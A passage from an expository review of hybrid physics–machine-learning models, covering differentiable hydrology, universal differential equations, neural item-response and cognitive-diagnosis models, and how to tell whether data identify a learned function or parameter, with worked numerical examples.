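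Tsai and colleagues caution that rain and energy drive evapotranspiration so strongly that even poor parameters give fair results, and that soil moisture constrains only part of the model. They consider it unreasonable to expect any method to find the most realistic parameters from such data. *Differentiable modeling to unify machine learning and physical models and advance Geosciences* (2023) makes a stronger claim, listing the ability to address equifinality among the method's great advantages. The soil moisture test supports only the claim that the method reduces equifinality.

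The network can also supply parameters for rivers without flow records. In a worldwide test, Tsai and colleagues kept whole basins out of training and used HBV to predict their streamflow. The median Kling–Gupta efficiency, another score where 1 is perfect, was 0.56, compared with 0.48 for a leading earlier method that used the same eight attributes. Many of the held-out basins had neighbours in the training data, so the test is easier than predicting a river in a region with no records.

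### Constant parameters and daily parameters

In *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022) asked whether two HBV parameters should change from day to day. The first, β, controls how much rain runs off wet soil. The share that runs off is the soil's wetness, as a fraction of its capacity, raised to the power β. If 20 mm of rain falls on half-full soil, 10 mm runs off when β is 1 and 2.5 mm when β is 3. The second, γ, is an exponent they added to describe how evapotranspiration falls as the soil dries.

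In the constant version, each basin has one β and one γ for the whole simulation. In the daily version, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which retains information about past weather, supplies new values every day. Feng and colleagues trained the models on fifteen years of streamflow from 671 American basins and tested them on the next fifteen.

| Model | Streamflow score | Baseflow correlation | Evapotranspiration correlation |
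|---|---|---|---|
| Original HBV, constant parameters | 0.628 | 0.621 | 0.788 |
| HBV with γ, constant parameters | 0.694 | 0.729 | 0.787 |
| HBV with γ, daily β | 0.711 | 0.692 | 0.790 |
| HBV with γ, daily γ | 0.712 | 0.726 | 0.833 |
| HBV with γ, both daily | 0.715 | 0.745 | 0.848 |
| LSTM without a simulator | 0.72 | none | none |

The streamflow score is the median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. Baseflow is the part of a river's flow that comes slowly from groundwater. An LSTM that predicts streamflow directly does not represent stores of water, so it cannot divide the flow into parts or estimate evapotranspiration.

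With daily parameters, the model performed almost as well as the LSTM, but the change also altered what β describes. The learned β was highest in October and lowest in March or April, which means that the same rain on equally wet soil produced more runoff in spring. Feng and colleagues suggest that β reflects the effect of deep groundwater, which builds up over the winter but does not influence runoff in HBV. Thicker vegetation in summer may also contribute. If they are right, the daily β combines the soil's response with processes missing from the equations, although it has the same place in the formula as the constant β.

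In the single-store model, if k can change every day, setting k(t) = Q(t)/S(t) reproduces any flow smaller than the store. A network that could predict the flow from the weather could therefore pass its prediction through k, and k would then no longer describe how the basin drains. Feng and colleagues warn against using too many daily parameters for this reason, and say that groundwater drainage rates in particular should stay constant. They want a physical justification for each daily parameter and a limit on its importance. In their model, making both parameters daily raised the streamflow score only from 0.694 to 0.715.

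*Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025) uses an LSTM for the daily parameters and a separate, simpler network for the constant ones. It simulates runoff for about 2.94 million small basins, because averaging over a large basin hides local floods. Averaging also changes the parameters. Suppose β is 2 throughout a basin, but half of the basin is at 90 percent of its soil capacity and the other half is at 10 percent. If rain falls evenly, 41 percent of it runs off. A model that treats the basin as one unit, with the average wetness of 50 percent, needs a β of about 1.3 to match this. Each value is correct at its own scale, but a hydrologist cannot use it at the other.

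### How independent the checks are

Supporters of differentiable models cite the agreement with baseflow and evapotranspiration data as evidence that the simulators correctly represent processes inside the basin. The baseflow data are a weaker check than the evapotranspiration data because hydrologists calculate baseflow by filtering streamflow records, and Feng and colleagues had fitted their models to streamflow in the same basins. They say that the agreement is not surprising and that different filters can give quite different results. A high correlation shows that the model's slow store produces the slow part of the flow, but not that this water came from the ground.

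The satellite estimates of evapotranspiration use separate observations, such as leaf area, but they also come from a model and can be wrong. Matching them is easier for HBV because it calculates evapotranspiration by scaling down a potential rate that depends on temperature and latitude, so its inputs already contain much of the seasonal cycle. The original HBV and the version with a constant γ both reached a correlation of 0.79 with the satellite estimates, even though their streamflow scores were far apart.

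Conservation of water also helps the model estimate average evapotranspiration. The amount of water stored in a basin changes little over many years, so if the basin receives 1,000 mm of rain a year and the model correctly predicts 400 mm of streamflow, its average evapotranspiration must be about 600 mm a year, whatever its parameters are. The timing of evapotranspiration is harder to get right, and using a daily γ raised the correlation from 0.787 to 0.833.

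A daily β alone improved the streamflow score but lowered the baseflow correlation from 0.729 to 0.692, so better predictions came with a less credible division of the flow. Hybrids with deliberately implausible structures can also correlate well with outside data, which *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) cites as a further reason for caution.

### An unknown rate inside a differential equation

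A parameter in a daily simulator also depends on the length of the time step. A store that loses half its water in a day has k = 0.5, but an hourly version of the same model needs k = 0.028. Feng and colleagues point out that placing the network in a differential equation, which describes the rate of change at each instant, can avoid this dependence.

Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, gave this design its name and built software for it. Gaskin, Bankowski and Winkelmann (2026), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Hybrid Neural Models*, observe that the field still lacks consistent terminology, and Álvarez Chaves and colleagues count differentiable river models as universal differential equations too. For an ordinary differential equation, the form is

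du/dt = f(u, t, p, U(u, t; w))

where u is the state of the system, f the known part of the equation, p its named parameters and U a network with weights w. The general definition also allows delays, random disturbances and variation in space. If f consists of nothing but U, the model is a neural ordinary differential equation and contains no domain theory.

Rackauckas and colleagues demonstrate the idea with x prey and y predators:

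dx/dt = r·x + U₁(x, y)

dy/dt = −m·y + U₂(x, y)

The scientist knows the birth rate r of the prey and assumes that predators die at a constant rate m, but does not know how the two species affect each other. In the simulation, the true interaction terms were −a·x·y and b·x·y. Rackauckas and colleagues trained the networks on frequent counts of prey and sparse counts of predators. They then used symbolic regression, which looks for a short formula that matches a curve, and recovered the correct equations. Symbolic regression failed when they applied it directly to the data.

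U₁ has a clear meaning because r is known. The equation already accounts for births, so U₁ is the rate at which predators change the number of prey. The meaning of U₂ is less certain because U₂ can offset any error in m, just as the neural remainder could offset any error in the spring's stiffness. A preference for short formulas may resolve this ambiguity, and an experiment that measures m, the rate at which predators die without prey, would also resolve it.

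To train such a model, the program needs to know how each weight affects the solution at the times of the measurements. It could solve one additional equation for each weight, but this becomes slow with hundreds of weights. The adjoint method solves backwards in time for a single quantity λ(t), the effect on the loss of a small change in the state at time t. For one state variable, with F as the right-hand side of the equation,

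dλ/dt = −λ · ∂F/∂u

and λ jumps at each measurement. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is the integral of λ · ∂F/∂w over time.

If a cell makes a protein at a constant rate and the protein decays at a rate of 1 per hour, 37 percent of any extra protein made one hour before a measurement is left at the measurement. One hour before the measurement, λ is therefore 37 percent of its final value. If a network instead computes the production rate from the amount of protein, training on a measurement above the prediction mostly raises the learned rate at the protein levels of the last few hours before the measurement.

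Some programs save memory by running the equation backward from the final state to reconstruct the earlier ones. In reverse, decay becomes growth, so a tiny error in this protein's level would grow by a factor of nearly 500 million over twenty hours. Rackauckas and colleagues report that the gradient calculation of one widely used package broke down on six of eight test systems. Their own software can store the intermediate states instead. It can also differentiate the solver's arithmetic step by step, as the hydrologists do with HBV.

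The learned function is readable because the equation has already settled what it stands for. Loman and Baker write their models as reaction networks, in which every event changes the amounts in a fixed way. An infection, for example, turns one healthy person into one infected person. With H healthy and I infected people, and a recovery rate q, the equations are

dH/dt = −U(H, I)

dI/dt = U(H, I) − q·I

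The same network appears in both equations with opposite signs, so it can only move people from one group to the other. A softplus output keeps it from becoming negative. Because the network has only two inputs, a researcher can plot it as a surface. A height of 30 at H = 900 and I = 100 means 30 new infections a day. If the modeller wrote the infection term as U·H·I instead, the network would return 0.00033 at the same point, which is the number of daily infections per pair of one healthy and one infected person. Either plot is reliable only for combinations of H and I that occurred in the data, and even there another surface may fit equally well.

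### Inferring abilities from test answers

In psychology, the theory at the end of the path is usually a measurement model, which describes how a hidden quantity produces observable answers. Item response theory is the standard example for tests. It gives the probability that student j answers item i correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σₖ aᵢₖ·θⱼₖ − bᵢ)))

Here θ is the student's ability in skill k, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which measures how strongly success depends on that skill. A student with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering an item with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.5.

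Standard estimation methods average over every possible combination of abilities, so the work grows exponentially with the number of abilities. *Interpretable Variational Autoencoders for Cognitive Models* (Curi, Converse and colleagues, 2019) used a variational autoencoder instead. It handled a sample twenty times larger than the leading method could, in a fortieth of the time. The encoder takes all of a student's right and wrong answers and returns a probability distribution for the student's abilities. The program draws a set of abilities from this distribution, and the decoder uses them to predict the answers. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises distributions that are far from a fixed prior, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

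The decoder has no hidden layer and is exactly the item response formula, just as an equation of motion can serve as the decoder for a pendulum. *ML2Pvae*, Converse's guide to software for these models, works through a simulated test with 30 items and 3 skills. The encoder has 686 weights, none of which means anything by itself. The decoder has up to 90 discriminations and 30 difficulties. These are also network weights, but the theory defines each one because the decoder connects skills directly to items.

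### What the expert table fixes

Each input to the decoder must also be matched to a specific skill. An expert does this with a table called a Q-matrix, which has a 1 wherever an item requires a skill and a 0 everywhere else. The decoder has no connection between a skill and an item where the table has a 0.

Without the table, the abilities could rotate. Suppose a test measures addition, θ₁, and geometry, θ₂. A model could replace them with u = (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 and v = (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2. An item that depends only on addition, with a discrimination of 1, would then have a weight of 0.71 on both u and v, and every prediction would be the same. If θ₁ and θ₂ have independent standard normal priors, u and v do too, so the prior fits both versions equally well. The table rules out the rotated version because it allows this item only one non-zero weight.

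The table does not fix the sign of the abilities. If every student's addition ability and every discrimination for addition changed sign, the zeros would stay where they were and the predictions would not change, but the students best at addition would have the lowest ability scores. Requiring non-negative discriminations rules this out.

The two constraints are not always enough. Suppose that every geometry item also requires addition, and that one of them depends on θ₁ + θ₂. The model could represent this as 0.5·θ₁ + 1·(θ₂ + 0.5·θ₁), with the expression in brackets as its geometry score. The zeros are in the right places and the weights are positive, but the geometry score now includes half of the addition score. If the two skills are independent, this new score has a correlation of 0.45 with addition. Ruling this out requires either an assumption about how the skills correlate or items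 that require geometry alone. *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026) gives such single-skill items a central role in its results for related models, and assumes that having the skill makes success on them more likely.

The data don't determine the origin or scale of ability. The predictions stay the same if every student's ability rises by 1 and each item's difficulty rises by its discrimination, or if every ability doubles and the discriminations are halved. The prior fixes both origin and scale by convention, much as choice modellers fix the scale of utility. An ability of 1.2 therefore means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the population that the prior describes, and an ability of zero means average ability, not a complete lack of knowledge. The autoencoder enforces the prior only through a penalty, so the fitted scale can drift.

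### How well the autoencoder recovered known abilities

Converse, Curi and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of multidimensional item response theory models with correlated latent variables*, tested recovery on simulated students whose skills were correlated. The autoencoder cannot estimate these correlations, so Converse and colleagues supplied in advance the true correlations, rough estimates from the students' answers, or the false assumption that all skills were independent.

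| Simulated test | Method | Typical error in discrimination | Correlation of true and estimated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 skills, 50 items | Standard sampling method | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 6 skills, 50 items | Autoencoder, true correlations | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 6 skills, 50 items | Autoencoder, estimated correlations | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 6 skills, 50 items | Autoencoder, independent skills | 0.12 | 0.69 |
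| 20 skills, 200 items | Autoencoder, true correlations | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| 20 skills, 200 items | Autoencoder, estimated correlations | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 20 skills, 200 items | Autoencoder, independent skills | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Given the true correlations, the autoencoder did as well as the standard method for 6 skills, and it still worked for 20, where the standard methods were too slow to run. It estimated the items' parameters much more accurately than the students' abilities. With a correlation of 0.75 between estimated and true ability, the estimates account for only a little over half of the variation in true ability. The standard method had the same difficulty because the test, with only about ten items for each skill, contains too little information about each student. These scores can describe a large group of students but are too uncertain for decisions about individuals.

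The average correlation also hides some complete failures. In the simulated test with 20 skills, the autoencoder that assumed independence set the discriminations for two skills close to zero, as if they had no effect on the answers, although both did. A similar failure occurred on a real English examination, where the estimates of one of three abilities were close to zero for every student. A user who trusted the label would have concluded that students did not differ in that ability.

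The estimated correlations caused a different problem, because in the test with 20 skills they were too high by 0.61 on average. The discriminations for any one skill were still roughly in proportion, but each skill had its own scale, so an analyst could not have compared them across skills. Nobody knows the true correlations in a real test, so the two less accurate versions are the realistic ones. Converse and colleagues add that if the table assigned every skill to every item, the outputs might not be interpretable as abilities at all.

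### Cognitive diagnosis networks

The logistic formula is itself an assumption about how ability leads to correct answers. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) replaced it with a learned function and found a significantly better fit, but warned that greater ability might then no longer mean a greater chance of success. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cognitive Diagnosis for Intelligent Education Systems*, learn the function while keeping this property. Their model gives each student a proficiency between 0 and 1 for each concept, such as ordering fractions, and each exercise a difficulty on the same scale. For a given exercise, it calculates

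x = q ∘ (h − d) · c

where h lists the student's proficiencies, d the exercise's difficulties and c is its discrimination. The list q is the exercise's row in the expert table, and the symbol ∘ means that the model multiplies the lists entry by entry, which removes every concept the exercise does not need. A network with only positive weights turns x into the probability of a correct answer, so higher proficiency can never lower it.

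On records from an online tutoring system, the network predicted 71.9 percent of answers correctly, compared with 70.1 percent for a logistic model with several abilities. Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of students to check whether the one with the higher estimated proficiency in a concept tended to do better on exercises that involve it. The estimates agreed with performance much less when they removed either the expert table or the restriction to positive weights.

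This check concerns the order of students within one concept, which is all that the model's equations determine. In the paper's example, one student had a proficiency of 0.60 in ordering fractions and correctly answered an exercise with a difficulty of 0.35. Adding 0.1 to every student's proficiency and every exercise's difficulty in this concept would leave each difference h − d, and so each prediction, unchanged. The network has no prior to prevent such a shift, which could differ between concepts. A teacher can therefore conclude that one student is better at fractions than another, but not that a student with 0.60 in fractions and 0.40 in geometry is better at fractions than at geometry. *Towards the Identifiability and Explainability for Personalized Learner Modeling* (2023) accordingly treats identifiability as a requirement separate from monotonicity.

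*Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) uses a small set of mechanistic parameters to describe how a student's proficiency changes during practice. Data collected under designed conditions determine these parameters exactly, but ordinary observational records do not. The model predicts answers less accurately than a standard neural network on all three data sets. Its main use is to test whether a set of records contains enough information to determine the parameters.

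Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, applied a cognitive diagnosis network to 3,811 language models that had answered 9,523 benchmark questions. Writing the table of skills required by each question by hand would have taken too long, so they had a language model list the skills and grouped those into 100 broader ones. They then trained the network five times from different starting weights. Two runs' estimates of the same skill had an average correlation of 0.96. For a neural model without a table, the correlation was about zero. It rose to between 0.10 and 0.43 after they rotated one run to match the other as closely as possible, so rotation explained only part of the disagreement. However, the model without a table was somewhat better at predicting answers to new questions.

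Estimates can agree across runs and still have the wrong label. If the table listed geometry questions under algebra, every run would make the same mistake. Arda and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.73 between a model's estimated skills and its accuracy on new questions that involve them, but they use the same table to identify those questions. The only evidence from outside the table comes from three human annotators, who reviewed 780 skill-question pairs. In 84 percent of the pairs, a majority judged that the question required the skill.

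## When the data do not single out one meaning

The spring with a neural remainder had many possible stiffnesses that all predicted the same forces, and measuring more forces could not have separated them. In other models, only the true value fits perfectly, but the measurements are too few or too noisy to distinguish it from nearby values. A quantity is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free observations would determine a single value for it. It is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy observations at hand determine it closely enough to be useful. More data of the same kind can solve a practical problem, but a structural one requires the modeller to change the equations, add an assumption or measure something else.

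Hybrid models need a second division because their unknowns include functions as well as numbers. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (Loman, Browning and Baker, 2026) calls an unknown function globally identifiable if every choice of the unknowns that produces the same observations includes that function. The function is only locally identifiable if other functions could produce the same observations, but none of them is close to it. In the equation dX/dt = f(X) + 1/f(X), for example, the data cannot distinguish f from 1/f because swapping them leaves the sum unchanged.

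The question has to be whether the data determine the network's function, not its weights, because reordering the hidden units changes the weights without changing the function. So does doubling every weight into a rectifier unit, along with the unit's constant, and halving the weights out of it. The weights would therefore be undetermined even if the data fixed the function exactly.

### A protein that promotes its own production

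Loman and Baker show how easily a hybrid model can lose a parameter with their self-activation loop, in which a protein promotes its own production and decays at a constant rate:

dX/dt = A(X) − d·X

In their simulation, the true production rate is A(X) = 0.6·X³/(X³ + 0.3³) and the true decay rate d is 0.5. Suppose a biologist knows neither and uses a network for A. For any other decay rate d\*, there is a production function that compensates exactly:

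A\*(X) = A(X) + (d\* − d)·X

Substituting both into the equation gives

A\*(X) − d\*·X = A(X) + d\*·X − d·X − d\*·X = A(X) − d·X

Here are the production rates that go with three different decay rates:

| Amount X | Production if d = 0.5 (true) | Production if d\* = 0.8 | Production if d\* = 0.3 | Net change in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.390 | 0.240 | 0.150 |
| 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.713 | 0.413 | 0.233 |
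| 1.0 | 0.584 | 0.884 | 0.384 | 0.084 |

All three versions have the same net change at every X, so they give the same trajectory from any starting amount. Even perfect data would determine only the difference A(X) − d·X. The network's output is clearly defined as the rate of production at protein level X, but its value is still undetermined.

Loman and Baker fitted 40 simulated measurements with 5 percent noise. When they assumed a Hill function with unknown parameters, repeated fits gave almost the same production curve, with an average distance of 0.025 between curves. When they used a neural network instead, the average distance was 3.98, although the network fit the data just as well.

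Loman and colleagues prove a general version. If an equation adds an unknown function of X to a known term in X that has its own free parameter, the function can compensate for any change in that parameter. If every equation in the model has this form and the experimenter measures every variable, the data determine the right-hand side of each equation but not how it divides into known and unknown terms. Fitting a neural ordinary differential equation, which contains no theory, recovers those right-hand sides equally well. A biologist therefore learns no more about the mechanism from fitting the hybrid model than from fitting the network alone, even though the hybrid model's parameters have scientific names.

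### Adding constraints one at a time

Biologists usually also know that production should level off at high X, because a cell has a limited capacity to make protein. The slope of A\* is the slope of A plus (d\* − d), and the slope of A falls to zero at high X, so A\* can level off only if d\* = d. Requiring production to level off therefore makes both the decay rate and the production function unique.

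Suppose the biologist assumes only that more protein never reduces production. Then d\* − d cannot be negative, because the slope of production approaches d\* − d at high X. This rules out 0.3, for which production in the table falls from 0.413 to 0.384, but still allows 0.8 and every other value above 0.5.

Requiring only that production is never negative gives

d\* ≥ d − A(X)/X

The network has to follow the formula for A\* only at protein levels that occur in the data. Elsewhere it can take any non-negative value without affecting the fit. In the simulation, X rises from 0.18 towards about 1.18. While X rises, production exceeds decay, so A(X)/X is greater than d and the lower bound on d\* is negative. Non-negativity therefore doesn't rule out any positive decay rate on these data. If the formula also had to hold at very high X, where A(X)/X is close to zero, d\* would have to be at least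 about d.

The other two constraints also depend on which levels the data cover. A network that followed A(X) + 0.3·X up to 1.18 and then levelled off would satisfy the saturation requirement and fit every measurement with a decay rate of 0.8. The monotonicity constraint is only slightly weaker here, because true production has almost levelled off by 1.18. Its slope there is 0.024, so d\* must still be at least 0.476.

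The biologist could determine d by starting some cultures with far more protein. If production has saturated at 0.6, X changes at a rate of 0.6 − 5 = −4.4 when X is 10, and at 0.6 − 10 = −9.4 when X is 20. The rate falls by 5 over 10 units of protein, so d is 0.5.

Loman and Baker's fits did show an upper limit on d, which none of these constraints explains. They think their small network could not represent the steep, nearly straight production curves that a high decay rate requires. A larger network would move a limit like this, which is easy to mistake for information about the protein.

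### Help from the rest of the equations

In the predator-prey model of Rackauckas and colleagues, the network U₂ could offset any error in the predators' death rate m. Loman and colleagues show that this ambiguity disappears if the modeller measures both species and requires the interaction to be zero whenever either is absent. To offset a 0.1 increase in m, U₂ would have to include the term 0.1·y, which breaks this requirement because it is not zero when there are predators but no prey. In practice, the requirement helps most if the data include times when prey are scarce.

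Using the same function in two equations can also help. In the epidemic equations, the number of healthy people falls by exactly U(H, I), so counts of healthy people determine U. Counts of infected people then determine the recovery rate.

A species that nobody measures causes trouble of its own. Loman and colleagues give a model in which one function is the only unknown and perfect data still cannot recover it:

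dX₁/dt = f(X₂) − X₁

dX₂/dt = (X₁ − 1)·X₂

If the experimenter measures only X₁, the data do not determine the scale of X₂. Doubling X₂ throughout and stretching f to match leaves X₁ unchanged. The experimenter can recover the shape of f, but not the concentration of X₂ at which f begins to rise.

### Profiles and ensembles

For larger models, the algebra can become unmanageable, and it doesn't account for noise. Modellers then examine the fits. For a single parameter, they can use the profile likelihood, as Loman and Baker also did for the chain of four species. The modeller fixes d at some value, refits everything else, including the network, and records the best log-likelihood. Repeating this over a range of values gives a curve whose peak is the best overall fit.

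The values of d where the curve is within 1.92 of its peak form an approximate 95 percent confidence interval. The number 1.92 is half of 3.84, the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. At the edge of the interval, the data are e^(−1.92), or about 0.15, times as probable under the best model with that value of d as under the best model overall. If the curve is a parabola, the edges lie 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

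A completely flat profile points to a structural problem, and a broad plateau that eventually drops points to a practical one. The profile takes a lot of computation because every point on it requires another round of training. It can also be too narrow, because if training fails to find the network that would compensate for a particular value of d, the likelihood drops there and that value looks excluded.

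For a function, Loman and Baker build an ensemble by training the model from many random starting points, usually until they have 100 to 200 good fits, and then compare the learned curves. Because their data were simulated, they knew the true parameters and could keep every fit that matched the data at least as well as those parameters did. With real data, a modeller could keep the fits whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best. Loman and Baker tried this cutoff and got similar results.

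If two good fits have different curves, the data have not determined the curve. Agreement between fits is much weaker evidence that the data have determined it, as Loman and Baker acknowledge. All the fits share one network design and one training algorithm, which may lead to the same solution every time even though others exist.

### Pushing the fits apart

An experiment with H2CM, a hybrid model of the global water and carbon cycles, shows how misleading such agreement can be. Observations constrain total evapotranspiration, but not how it divides into transpiration, which passes through plants, and evaporation from soil and wet leaves. In *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of H2CM from different random starting points. Transpiration's share of the total differed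 by only 0.031 across the copies.

They then trained ten copies together and pushed each one away from the copies with the next higher and next lower average transpiration. They removed from each repulsive step the part that would change the main loss to first order and limited the size of the rest, because adding the repulsion to the loss would have let training reduce accuracy to increase variety. They made this correction after the optimiser, AdamW, had rescaled the step for each weight separately, since the rescaling would have undone an earlier correction.

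The transpiration share now differed by up to 0.491 between copies. For every 100 mm of evapotranspiration, estimates of the plants' contribution differed by up to 49 mm among the repelled copies, compared with about 3 mm among the randomly started ones. The repelled copies fit the test data no worse. Their median test loss was 1.876, compared with 1.919 for the random starts, and their worst was 2.034, compared with 2.130.

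A hydrologist who relied on the random starts would have reported a range about sixteen times too narrow. Even the wider range is a lower bound, because each copy moves away only from its nearest neighbours. Gikalo and colleagues tested one model and one hidden quantity, and accepted any copy that fitted better than the worst random start, which is a fairly lenient standard. Still, the result casts doubt on the common practice of training a hybrid model five or ten times and treating the spread as its uncertainty.

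### Measuring a second species

Loman and Baker extended the self-activation loop so that X promotes a second species Y, which in turn promotes X:

dX/dt = A(Y) − d·X

dY/dt = X − d·Y

This version is structurally identifiable. They generated 20 measurements and compared a network with a Hill function whose parameters were unknown. The table gives the average distance between fitted curves.

| Data | Hill function | Network |
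|---|---|---|
| X only, 10% noise | 1.01 | 8.70 |
| X and Y, 10% noise | 0.0006 | 0.129 |
| X and Y, 30% noise | 0.0006 | 0.161 |

When only X was measured, both models fitted the measurements but predicted Y wrongly and gave a wide interval for d. Measuring Y as well solved these problems, and tripling the noise made the results only slightly worse. Measuring Y helps because the second equation contains no unknown function, so d = (X − Y′)/Y, where Y′ is the rate of change of Y. Once d is known, the first equation gives A.

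The trouble with X alone was practical, since X was enough to recover both d and the production function when there were 80 measurements with 1 percent noise.

The Hill formula added little in most of these tests, but it mattered when Y never rose above the level at which production reaches half its maximum. The formula then made it possible to infer the upper half of the curve from the lower half, while the network had no data for the upper half. The inference is accurate only to the extent that the formula is.

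The answer changes if the two species decay at different rates, c for X and d for Y. Suppose the experimenter measures only Y. Loman and colleagues eliminate X by differentiating the second equation and substituting the first:

Y″ = −(c + d)·Y′ + A(Y) − c·d·Y

Here Y′ is the rate of change of Y, and Y″ is the rate of change of Y′. Comparing moments when Y has the same value but is changing at different speeds reveals c + d. The data also determine A(Y) − c·d·Y, but not A(Y) and c·d separately. In their example, c is 0.8 and d is 0.3. Rates of 0.6 and 0.5 fit equally well if 0.06·Y is added to the production function, because their sum is the same and the added term offsets their larger product. When they fitted simulated data from eight starting conditions, the production functions in the good fits looked like the true one plus a straight line.

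The problem disappears if the two rates are known to be equal, because their sum then gives both. It also disappears if the experimenter knows the starting amounts of both species, because the initial rate of change of Y then gives d. Measuring X instead of Y works too, provided that the curve A has no flat stretches. An experimenter can work all this out on paper before deciding which protein to tag.

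### What an unknown function costs

In the two-species loop, replacing the Hill function with a network hardly widened the interval for d. Loman and Baker found a much higher price in a model of an insect population with eggs E, larvae L and adults M:

dE/dt = r·M − (0.2 + 0.05)·E

dL/dt = 0.2·E − (0.15 + m(L))·L

dM/dt = 0.15·L − 0.1·M

Adults lay eggs at an unknown rate r. Larvae compete for food, so their death rate m depends on their number L, and the simulation used m = 0.05 + 0.1·L + 0.2·L². The other rates were known. The data included the numbers of larvae and adults but not eggs, which the models had to infer. Loman and Baker created 40 data sets at each of ten quality levels, ranging from 30 measurements with 7 percent noise to 100 measurements with 1 percent noise.

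When only the quadratic form of m was known, instead of its exact values, the interval for r became much wider, the learned death rates varied much more, and the predicted numbers of eggs were much less accurate. Replacing the formula with a network made all three much worse again. With the network, better data improved the death-rate function and the egg predictions faster than they improved r, so improvement in one did not show how much the others had improved.

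The equations suggest a reason. If adults lay more eggs than the model assumes, more larvae hatch, and a higher death rate can remove the extra larvae before they mature. The two errors don't cancel exactly, because m depends only on the number of larvae. But in a growing population eggs and larvae increase together, so a flexible death rate can nearly cancel the error in egg laying. A quadratic is less able to do this because it can take fewer shapes.

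Two unknown functions can be easier to handle than one if the equations keep them apart. In the incoherent feedforward loop, a common arrangement of genes, X represses the production of Y and also speeds up the conversion of Y into Z:

dX/dt = 1 − d·X

dY/dt = R(X) − A(X)·Y − d·Y

dZ/dt = A(X)·Y − d·Z

Loman and Baker used 20 measurements of all three species with 25 percent noise, and replaced R, A or both with networks. The interval for d stayed about as narrow as when they knew both functions. This makes sense because the first equation determines d without involving either network. The third equation then gives A, and the second gives R.

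They conclude from plots of the fitted curves that both functions were recovered and that making one of them flexible had little effect on the other. But in their table of distances, the average distance between the fitted versions of A rose from 0.0009 to 1.06 when R became a network and A kept its Hill form, although the true A never exceeds 1. A few outlying fits may account for most of that average, but the claim of little effect needs further checking.

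### Checking and pruning the network

An earlier method by Giampiccolo, Reali and colleagues, in *Robust parameter estimation and identifiability analysis with hybrid neural ordinary differential equations*, looks for hidden trade-offs after a single training run. It computes how much the simulated observations would change if the theoretical parameters and the weights all changed slightly. Some combined changes leave the observations the same. In the self-activation loop, one of these raises d and shifts the weights so that production rises by the same amount. Because this change includes d, the method marks d as unidentifiable. A parameter can still be identifiable when the weights are ambiguous, as long as the changes that leave the observations the same involve only weights.

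This check covers only the area close to one fit, so a very different solution could exist elsewhere. Giampiccolo and colleagues also warn that penalties on the network's contribution, like the one in APHYNITY, do not always lead to the correct mechanistic part.

Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, go further and treat the weights as parameters to identify. They write a small network into the differential equation as an explicit formula and calculate a confidence interval for each weight from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to each parameter. They rank candidate networks by accuracy, size and the width of these intervals. They can then delete weights that are small and poorly determined, and refit the rest.

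The intervals are local, so this does not contradict Loman and Baker. Reordering the hidden units produces an equivalent network whose weights are far from the original ones, and the calculation does not reach that far. In a small enough network, each weight can be well determined near one solution. In the large conventional networks that Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto used for comparison, the weights were so redundant that the matrix could not be inverted.

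Their most useful finding is about which experiments to run. In one test, a network used only counts of infected people to learn how a disease's transmission rate changed over time. The figures below give the widest confidence interval as a percentage of the parameter's value.

| Data | Widest interval |
|---|---|
| One outbreak, 60 measurements | 1,757% |
| One outbreak followed for longer, 80 measurements | 474% |
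| Two outbreaks with different starting numbers, 40 measurements each | 17% |

The last two rows have the same number of measurements, so the large improvement comes from the variety. For a hybrid model of an oscillator, a second starting condition reduced the widest interval from 881 to 278 percent without more data, and pruning reduced it to 84 percent.

In the disease example, a conventional hybrid model with 34 parameters matched the epidemic curves to within about 1 percent but got the transmission rate wrong by 20 percent. The compact model, with 8 parameters, got the rate wrong by 0.16 percent. The conventional search had also tried a network of the compact model's design and did not recover the rate nearly as well, so size alone cannot explain the gap. The two approaches also used different training methods.

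Narrow intervals after pruning can be misleading, because they assume that the remaining weights can produce the true function. A small network rules out many functions only because it cannot represent them. If the network in the self-activation loop could not add a straight line to the production curve, the decay rate would look well determined. Loman and Baker's profile had an upper limit for the same reason.

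### Several recordings from the same heart

Variety in the data can also help identify settings inside a network. *HAPI-EP* (Vadhavkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) models the electrical activity of an individual heart. A known equation with one adjustable parameter, *a*, describes how each patch of muscle reacts to a stimulus. A small network describes how the signal spreads between patches, and its settings vary from heart to heart. An encoder infers *a* and the network's settings from electrical recordings.

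An autoencoder is usually trained to reconstruct the same recording that its encoder received. This leaves the network's settings, z, almost arbitrary. If the encoder returned z³ rather than z, the network could learn to take the cube root first, and the reconstruction would be identical. Vadhavkar and colleagues instead infer the settings from some recordings and use them to predict another recording from the same heart, in which the signal starts at a different place. Details specific to one recording don't help with this prediction.

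They give a theorem that, under certain conditions, the data then determine the settings up to an affine transformation. One condition is that the training data vary enough. With d normally distributed settings, at least 2d + 1 different values must occur. The theorem rules out the cube but still allows the settings to be stretched, shifted and mixed. Like an ability score without a prior, a setting has no fixed unit or origin, so a cardiologist could not read it as tissue conductivity without calibrating it against something else.

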